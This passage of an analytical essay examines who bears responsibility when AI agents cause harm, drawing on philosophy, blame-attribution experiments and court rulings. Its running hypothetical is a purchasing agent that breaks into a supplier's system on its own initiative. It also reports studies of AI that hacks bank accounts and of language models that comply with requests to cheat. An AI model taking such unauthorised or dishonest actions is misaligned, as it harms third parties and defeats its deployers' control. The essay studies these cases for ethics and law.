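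*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. In its example, an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps to avoid having to guard them as prisoners. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict the aircraft's choice and may have warned the buyers about this risk. He thinks it would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer, whose orders did not determine that choice, and that nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer.

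One can set out the argument as follows:

- Premise 1: People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
- Premise 2: Learning systems sometimes cause harm over which nobody who made or used them had enough control and foresight.
- Premise 3: The systems can't be responsible themselves.
- Conclusion: Nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning systems cause.

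This is a problem only if someone ought to be responsible. Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't call that a gap. Matthias himself accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. Sparrow argues that killing in war is different, because we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for their deaths. The supplier in the purchasing example may not need anyone to accept responsibility in this way, as long as someone repays the $100,000.

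### Responsibility for taking the risk

People can lack control over an outcome because of an earlier choice they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but could have chosen not to drive.

Sparrow considers this reply in the case of the commanding officer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails for weapons that choose their own targets. The weapons' supporters expect them to be more accurate than artillery, so their autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. He argues that if the weapon really chooses, the officer isn't responsible for its choice.

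But the officer still chose to send the weapon. That choice can be reckless whether the danger comes from the wind or from software, depending on how likely and serious the harm was and what the officer could have done to reduce it. Similarly, the retailer could not have predicted the exact break-in, but may have known that an agent with a web browser and instructions to cut costs might do something unauthorised. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

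If people are responsible for the risks they take, those who give a machine more autonomy may need to take more care. They don't have to foresee each act to be responsible for the risk, since tests before release can help a developer estimate how often its model attempts break-ins.

This reply doesn't cover people who took every reasonable precaution. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who think such cases are acceptable if the AI's makers keep the risk of failure as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. We already accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though nobody was careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume AI can have a standard of reasonable care like the one for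 bridges, which is still disputed.

### Can a machine remove responsibility without having any?

Sparrow also assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This isn't true of people. If the purchasing manager hired a human hacker to break into the supplier's system, the hacker would be acting autonomously, but both would be responsible. If the manager had hired the hacker only to negotiate, and the hacker had broken in without being asked, the manager's responsibility would depend on what they knew about the hacker and what access they had provided.

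Unlike the hacker, Sparrow's machines are not responsible for what they do. He compares them to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commander isn't in control, but understand too little to deserve punishment. The comparison only partly supports his conclusion. A commander who arms a child does something seriously wrong, partly because nobody can be sure what the child will do. The commander is therefore responsible for creating the danger, even if nobody is responsible for a particular killing in the way an adult soldier would be.

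Building machines that could be responsible would create another problem. Sparrow argues that we could punish a machine only if it could suffer in a way that mattered morally. An army that sent such machines into battle would again be risking the lives of its own soldiers, which it had hoped to avoid by using machines.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame, and they distinguish four gaps:

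- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for a harm. For example, a self-driving system may be involved in an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- Moral accountability: people can't explain their own decisions to others. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that relied on an opaque system.
- Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation of official decisions, because a public body relies on software whose private makers are harder to scrutinise.
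- Active responsibility: people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An engineering manager may think only about a product's technical benefits.

These gaps don't all grow with the machine's agency. The doctor's system may only classify images, and a public body can be hard to question even if it uses no AI. Even the culpability gap existed before learning machines, because large organisations have long had a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that none of them is clearly to blame. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down either to this problem or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group, depending on what kind of agency one thinks AI has.

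Closing one gap can leave others open. Good logs might let the retailer explain every step of the break-in without showing that anyone was at fault. A rule that made the retailer pay would compensate the supplier, but the supplier might still not learn why the break-in happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that new technical or legal tools alone will be enough. They recommend designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, for "meaningful human control", though they only sketch how this would work. The arrangement would follow the relevant human reasons and suit what people can do.

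### Triadic agency and the Volkswagen case

*AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) uses the Volkswagen emissions fraud to argue that a machine can be an essential part of a wrong without being responsible for it. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that detected when the car was being tested and switched on equipment to reduce emissions. During normal driving the software switched the equipment off, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

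Johnson and Verdicchio describe the Volkswagen fraud as a case of "triadic agency", which combines the contributions of a user, a designer and an artefact. The user is whoever commissions the artefact to achieve a goal, in this case the company's top management. The designers were the engineers, and the artefact was the defeat device, a piece of software. All three were necessary for the fraud. But the software had only causal agency, the power to make a difference to what happens, while the people also had intentional agency, the capacity to act on intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that only intentional agency can make someone responsible.

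Volkswagen's management said the engineers had added the device on their own initiative. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that management had set the targets for performance and emissions and had created a culture in which engineers were afraid to admit they could not meet them. The managers may share responsibility for the fraud even if they did not intend to break the law.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to get the car through the test without making the car more expensive. The AI writes software that works like the original defeat device. This resembles the version of the purchasing example in which the manager asks only for lower costs and the agent chooses the break-in. To find out who is responsible, they look at how the AI came about. Management may have asked for a system that solved problems regardless of the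 law. The engineers who built the AI may have ignored an instruction to keep it within the law, or failed to ask whether it would be used where legal requirements applied.

An investigation of this kind will always find human decisions, but it may not find a careless one. Management may have asked for a law-abiding system, and the engineers may have built and tested it with care. Johnson and Verdicchio assign responsibility only to humans because, they argue, this motivates people to behave well. This is a good reason to make companies answer for their machines, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame for a particular harm.

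They also deny that AI can have intentions the way humans do, though they admit they have no decisive evidence for this. Their conclusion about people doesn't depend on that denial. Even if List is right that an AI system can act on its own intentions, Volkswagen's managers would still have chosen to give it the task. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with older ideas of artificial agents, such as the Golem. It attributes the ethical risk to people handing over their responsibility rather than to the autonomy of machines.

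### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

Kiener argues that a person can be fully responsible without being the only one responsible, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, neither can offer the other's shot as an excuse. Kiener therefore rejects the assumption behind the idea that responsibility moves from people to machines, which is that any share the agent takes must come from someone else.

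Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little, in the sense of answerability. He claims that anyone who caused or contributed to a harm, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, owes those affected an explanation, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck, for example, owes the parents an explanation. In the same way, everyone who contributed to a fatal crash by a self-driving car may owe the victim's family one, including the programmers, the testers and the person who was using the car. But nobody can practically question all of them, and it would be arbitrary to pick out only a few.

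One can accept this and still think there is a gap in blame, since Kiener's lorry driver isn't to blame. Kiener replies that if everyone gave proper answers, it is unclear why we would also need to blame anyone, unless the answers revealed a fault. That seems plausible for the supplier, which mainly needs an explanation and its money back. It is less convincing for the bombed soldiers in Sparrow's example, whose families might reasonably want more than an explanation. In an earlier paper, *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring that they take responsibility for it, before or after the harm occurs.

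If the supplier can recover its loss only once, every dollar the developer pays reduces what the retailer owes by a dollar. When a court divides damages by percentage of fault, the percentages have to add up to 100. But they only determine how much each company pays, and two companies that each pay half may both have been fully to blame.

### Calculating a degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility that makes it possible to test the idea of a fixed sum with numbers:

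degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a party's act decisive, meaning that changing the act would then change the outcome. A party whose act did not cause the outcome scores 0.

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five other voters had switched sides, any remaining supporter would have been decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The five opponents score 0. The scores add up to 11/6 for the 11–0 vote and to 6 for the 6–5 vote.

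In the purchasing example, suppose the developer could have trained the model to refuse break-ins and the retailer could have confined the agent to placing orders, but neither did. If either safeguard alone would have stopped the intrusion, each party could have prevented it without the other's help, so each scores 1. Now suppose there were two ways into the supplier's system and each safeguard would have blocked a different one. Each party's safeguard would have stopped the intrusion only if the other party had also installed its own, so k is 1 for each party and each scores 1/2.

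The agent's choice can also be counted as a cause. If either safeguard would have been enough to prevent the intrusion, and the intrusion would not have happened without the agent's choice, that choice also scores 1. Counting it doesn't reduce the scores of the developer and the retailer, which remain 1 each.

The agent's independence sometimes lowers a person's score. Suppose the manager orders the break-in, but the agent has already decided to break in to save money. If we treat the order and the agent's own decision as two sufficient causes, the manager's score falls from 1 to 1/2. It would be strange to conclude that the manager deserves only half the blame, since the two assassins would also score 1/2 each and neither has any excuse.

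The score also depends on how one models the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model records only who threw, Suzy scores 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, she scores 1, unless the model rules out the possibility that Billy throws and misses.

Another limitation is that the formula counts changes, whatever their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one, both supporting the winner. If the first voter could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, that single change would have made the other vote decisive, so the voter with one vote scores 1/2. A small retailer could likewise get a substantial score even if the developer had far more power over the system.

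Chockler and Halpern's formula for responsibility deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, though they say moral judgements need both. They also apply the formula to parts of computer programs. A high score therefore means that something made a difference to an outcome, which is closer to causal responsibility than to blame.

### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what a party believed before acting. It is the average of the party's degrees of responsibility across the situations it considered possible, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and they know that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if they all thought each rifle equally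 likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the developer put the chance that the agent would try to break into a supplier's system at 30%, and the retailer put it at 5%. Each assumed that the other had no safeguard.

| | Developer | Retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, if either safeguard was enough | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blame, if either safeguard was enough | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
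| Responsibility, if both were needed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Blame, if both were needed | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.175 |

The developer has six times as much blame as the retailer in both cases, because it thought a break-in was six times as likely. Neither the responsibility scores nor the blame scores have to add up to 1.

A party could get a low degree of blame by being ignorant, so Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what the party should have believed. If a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, the degree of blame is 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs, but high based on what any competent doctor would have known. If the developer had published its estimate of 0.3 and nobody at the retailer read it, the retailer's degree of blame should arguably be calculated from 0.3 as well. "The agent acted on its own" is then a good excuse only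 if a careful company would have thought such behaviour unlikely.

### Cost and intention

Preventing harm can be expensive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice made all the difference to whether Tom died, but we don't usually blame people for failing to make such a sacrifice. They therefore compare what someone did with each alternative:

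blameworthiness = d × (N − c) / N

Here d is how much less likely the harm would have been under the alternative, and c is how much more the alternative would have cost. N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result among the alternatives.

Suppose the developer's safeguard would have reduced the chance of a break-in from 0.3 to 0, at an extra cost of 20 units. The developer's blameworthiness is 0.3 × 80/100 = 0.24 if N is 100, but 0.3 × 5/25 = 0.06 if N is 25. The formula accounts for cost, but someone still has to decide how much cost should matter by choosing N.

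Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also find that each member of a group can escape most of the blame. For example, a fishing community overfishes until the stocks collapse. Each fisherman correctly expects the others to overfish, so his restraint would have made little difference, and his blameworthiness can be much lower than an equal share. The same could happen in the purchasing example if it took both safeguards to prevent a break-in. If the developer is 90% sure that the retailer won't install its safeguard, the developer's would reduce the chance of a break-in only from 0.3 to 0.27. Ignoring cost, the developer's blameworthiness is just 0.03, although the two companies together could have reduced the chance to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also judging the group as if it were a single agent, but they leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

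They treat intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the act not affected that outcome. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. He would have planted it even if it could not harm Sibella, so he intends to kill Rufus but not her. Similarly, a manager who orders the agent to lower the supplier's prices may intend the savings without intending the supplier's loss. The loss still wouldn't be an accident, because the manager could easily have foreseen it.

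### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and found that people may wrongly hold someone responsible who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

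A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to judge whether this has happened. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be disabled when Uber's own system was driving.

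The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators, including its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was later charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

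Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and a real opportunity to prevent the death, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed the system and the job, and it could have kept a second means of stopping the car. If either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes would have prevented the death, both she and Uber score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Criminal liability requires more than causing a death, so the fact that only Vasquez was convicted doesn't prove that the prosecutors misapplied the law. It does show how the nearest human can bear the criminal consequences of a failure that a company also contributed to.

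Adding a human to the process therefore doesn't guarantee that the right person will be responsible. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who decides when to fire but relies on a computer to tell friend from foe. In the purchasing example, the retailer might require its manager to approve every order but show the manager only the goods and prices. Refusing the orders would have prevented the loss, so the manager's degree of responsibility is 1. But if nothing on the screen suggested the prices were false, and the manager had no other reason to suspect a break-in, the manager's degree of blame is close to 0.

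## How people divide blame between users, developers and AI

Jurors and customers could accept a machine's independence as an excuse for the people behind it, even though it may be a poor one. Psychologists test this by asking people to read a short story in which an AI system causes harm and rate how much blame each party deserves. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such studies, using a story much like the purchasing agent's. An AI system hacks into hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

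Carro and Lagnado recruited participants online in the UK and the US. The participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution. Each party had its own scale, so participants could blame one more without blaming another less.

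### When the AI chooses for itself

In the first study, 50 people read that a user called Henry Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. Of their written explanations, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned the AI's autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

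The second study compared three versions of the story, matching the three versions of the purchasing agent's break-in. In the first, Brown tells the AI to get money by hacking the bank. In the second, he asks only for money, and the AI decides how to get it. In the third, he only mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI hacks the accounts because it concludes that money would increase its own influence. Just over 50 people read each version.

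| Who chose what | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Foresight: AI | Foresight: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 | 52 | 81 |
| AI chose the means | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 | 69 | 42 |
| AI chose goal and means | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 | 69 | 41 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 27 between the first version and the second. Both changed by less than one point between the second and the third. With groups of this size, a real difference of about ten points between the last two versions could go undetected, but not one as large as the first change.

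Even that first step may not be due to the AI's agency alone, because Brown's conduct also changes. In the first version he orders a crime and is described as malicious, while in the second he asks for something harmless. The rise in the AI's blame is better evidence about agency, since the AI hacks the accounts in every version and the main difference is whose idea the hacking was.

Surprisingly, Brown still gets 49 in the third version, where he hasn't asked for anything. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports a similar result for people riding in fully self-driving cars, who received some blame for a crash although they did none of the driving. One suggested explanation is that by getting into the car, riders seem to accept some responsibility for what it does.

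### The same act by a human and by an AI

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. The table combines the blame ratings with those from the second study.

| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
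| Is asked only for money, and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

The human got more blame than the AI in every role. The gap was widest, at 40 points, for the party that hacked the bank on the other's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse. A human who obeys a criminal order therefore seems to share the criminal aim, while an AI that obeys seems compelled by its instructions. The gap was half as wide when the hacker had chosen the crime, which fits this explanation.

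These comparisons involve participants from different studies, and those in the third were on average about seven years older than those in the second. Age seems unlikely to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points, but a single study that randomly assigned people across all the versions would provide stronger evidence.

### Adding the developer

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer found in testing that its system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer failed to do enough security testing, and Brown leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping, although the developer expects users to watch it.

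| Version | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer slightly more when the AI chose the crime than when the user did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If people thought the AI's independence excused the developer, they should have blamed the developer less. That inference is uncertain, because the developer's fault also differs between the versions. Participants did think the developer was less able to foresee the loss when the AI made the choice (62, compared with 81).

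Carro and Lagnado conclude that these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. The results do suggest that people look for a human to blame even when the AI plays the leading role. But philosophers who believe in the gap mostly worry about harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care, and this developer was careless or worse in both versions. A study of the gap would need a story in which the developer had tested the system properly.

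Adding the developer also seemed to reduce the blame on the user, Brown, when the AI chose to hack. His blame was 50 in the second study and 36 in the fourth, even though in the fourth he had neglected to supervise the AI. The AI's blame went from 74 to 68, which was not a significant change. When Brown ordered the hack, adding the developer made no difference to his blame.

The evidence that the developer's presence caused this fall is weak. The difference between the fall in the user's ratings and the fall in the AI's was not statistically significant. The stories also differ in that Brown wants the money for his own political campaign in the second study but not in the fourth. In the first study, which has no campaign either, his blame was 45, and a fall from 45 to 36 could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

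### Splitting the AI in two

The fifth study described the AI as two components: a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When Brown ordered the hack, people rated his blame at 93, the language model's at 48 and the tool's at 50. When the AI chose to hack, they rated Brown's blame at 28, the language model's at 70 and the tool's at 79.

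Brown had done nothing different, yet people blamed him far less than in the first study (45) or the second (50). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the components and so left less for the user, although nobody had told them to divide a fixed amount.

If this is right, the way a lawyer describes an AI agent could affect how much people blame its user. The retailer might benefit from presenting its purchasing agent as several pieces of software. But listing the agent's tools separately could also remind a jury that the retailer chose them.

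### Why earlier studies seem to disagree

Research on cars appears to contradict the finding that people blame an AI more than its user. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used stories about cars with two drivers, one to steer and one to monitor and take over if necessary. Either could be a human or a machine. A pedestrian died in each story, and participants rated blame and causal responsibility, which the researchers combined into one score out of 100.

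In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course until the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed the driver that made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both were at fault. For these stories, participants in the first two studies blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. The gap varied a lot, and was less than 3 points in the last study, which had 2,000 participants.

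A human's presence reduced the machine's score. The machine scored 75.6 when it hit the pedestrian with no human driver, 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it, and 48.5 when it was monitoring a human. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation when a human was also at fault, as in the Tempe crash.

The bank-hacking results largely fit the same pattern. When Brown orders the crime and the AI commits it, both have done wrong, and people blame Brown more. When Brown's request is harmless, only the AI has clearly broken a norm, and people blame the AI more. The setting also matters, because a driver has a duty to watch the road, while nothing in the second study gives Brown a duty to watch the AI.

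Closeness to the harm seems to matter less. The AI that hacked the bank on Brown's orders was closer to the loss than he was, but got less blame. In the car studies, which driver had the last chance to act usually made little difference. Closeness may still matter between parties of the same kind, since the component that carried out the hack got somewhat more blame than the one that planned it.

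Norms and closeness can't explain why results differ between studies in which a human and a machine do exactly the same thing. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. Participants judged the act about equally wrong in all three cases, and their judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Later papers summarise the blame results differently. Carro and Lagnado report that the robot got less blame than the human or the company, whereas a 2026 study of mock jurors describes blame for the three as relatively similar.

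Each participant in Stuart and Kneer's study read about only one kind of Jarvis and didn't rate anyone else. The study therefore shows how much people are willing to blame a robot, but not whether they blame its maker less as a result.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports studies that used data from early 2022. In one, participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its management team, its programmer, the company and the government. Some participants read that the AI was named Tony and was "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. They assigned Tony 10.2% of the responsibility, compared with 5.8% for an AI without a name or personality. The company's share was 23.2% when the AI was Tony and 29.5% when it was not.

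Both differences were barely significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on the usual two-sided one, so they are weak evidence that a company benefits from giving its product a personality. In another of Joo's studies, participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale. A humanlike description again increased the AI's blame, but the company's blame didn't fall and, if anything, rose slightly. When answers have to add up to 100%, any extra share for the AI must come from another party, so the method may have produced the shift.

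Autonomous behaviour can have a similar effect to a personality. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit if it behaved autonomously, even when this behaviour didn't directly contribute to the task.

### From ratings to fault percentages

Participants gave these ratings under different conditions from those in which a jury reaches a verdict. Most were people who take online surveys for small payments, and Carro and Lagnado's came from only two wealthy countries. They read a few paragraphs that stated exactly who had decided what. In a real dispute, the parties might disagree about whether the AI came up with the break-in by itself, and jurors would hear evidence from both sides and discuss it before deciding.

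Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, used a method somewhat closer to a trial. They taught 199 Americans a simplified legal test of fault, based on lack of care, causation and foreseeability. Each participant then read two stories, such as one in which an AI deletes a business's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.

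About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Some excused the company because the AI had acted independently. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had given identical answers to one of the stories, but they reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways:

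| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, and the second increased everyone's share roughly in proportion. The third reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's.

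In 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share of the fault and the deployer took on less than the AI's full share. That includes people who, like the second participant, scaled up their first answers. In 27% of cases, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share. Some of these people may have changed their minds, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included. But the result suggests that a jury that can't blame the AI won't necessarily blame the company that deployed it. If the victim is given a larger share of the fault, they may receive less compensation.

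Nguyen and colleagues, unlike Joo, found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and believing that AI has a mind. This may be because they asked about the AI systems that participants used in daily life, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story.

### Vague instructions and cheating

In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the user who makes a vague request is innocent. Real users may be vague on purpose. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with real money. Participants saw ten die rolls and received 1 cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. In the first study, 597 people took part and those assigned to use the program had no choice about it. In the second, 801 took part and could choose whether to use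 it. The results were very similar:

| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by writing a rule, someone must tell the program to report a roll of 2 as a 6. Turning a dial towards profit doesn't require spelling out the lie, and Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. They used a strict classification that counted any setting on the seven-step dial other than full accuracy as at least partial cheating, but the main results also held when they measured how far the reports departed from the actual rolls.

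Vague instructions may make it easier for a user to ask for something wrong and may reduce the user's blame if an AI agent does it. A purchasing manager who tells the agent only to cut costs may have no idea that it could break into a supplier's system, or may prefer not to know how it will find the savings. The agent chooses the method in either case, so its independence doesn't show whether the manager was unaware of the risk or chose not to know.

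The dial probably exaggerates how often this happens with today's agents, which usually take instructions in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for the die-roll task, only about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, and participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. But in a second task, which involved reporting income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, participants asked machines for slightly more dishonesty. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

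The larger difference was in how often human and AI agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

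In the die-roll task, general reminders about honesty did little to stop most models from misreporting the rolls. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message. A retailer could add a similar ban on entering suppliers' systems to every instruction its staff give the purchasing agent, but only if it had foreseen that danger.

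## How civil courts attribute an AI system's acts to companies

Real jurors don't rate blame on an open scale. They answer specific legal questions, which depend on how the law classifies what the system did. Civil courts have four main ways to connect an AI system's output to a company:

- The company's own act: what the system says or does counts as if the company had said or done it.
- A tool: the court looks past the system to the people who programmed or ran it, and asks what they knew.
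- A defective product: the maker is liable if a flaw in the design, manufacture or warnings contributed to the harm.
- Delegated work: a company whose system does part of another business's job counts as that business's legal agent and may be liable in that role.

The supplier in the purchasing example would have to prove different things under each legal theory. If the break-in counts as the retailer's own act, the supplier may not need to show that any employee knew about it. If the agent is only a tool, the employees' knowledge becomes central. In a product claim, the supplier would probably sue the developer, and it would need to show that a safer design was possible. If an outside firm handled the retailer's purchasing with its own software, the supplier could try to sue that firm as the retailer's legal agent.

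### The company's own statement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused a refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

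Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The best-known version of the argument is thus Rivers's summary of what Air Canada seemed to imply. An employee represented the airline, so no lawyer developed the argument.

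Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone reasonably relied on a careless false statement and lost money as a result. Although Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, Rivers found the company careless, partly because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

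The order is final, but Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and it does not bind any court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the legal step an incremental development from earlier cases that held people liable for what their pre-programmed tools did.

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went further on 28 May 2026. Someone had typed the name of a publisher's online shop into Google, followed by the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results, began with "yes" and described dishonest business practices. It connected two related Munich publishers with companies they had nothing to do with, and one of the sources it cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

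Google argued that its search engine only displayed other people's information automatically, so it could be liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. It added that users could check the overview by following the links. The court replied that the overview reworded the results and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the claims were Google's own.

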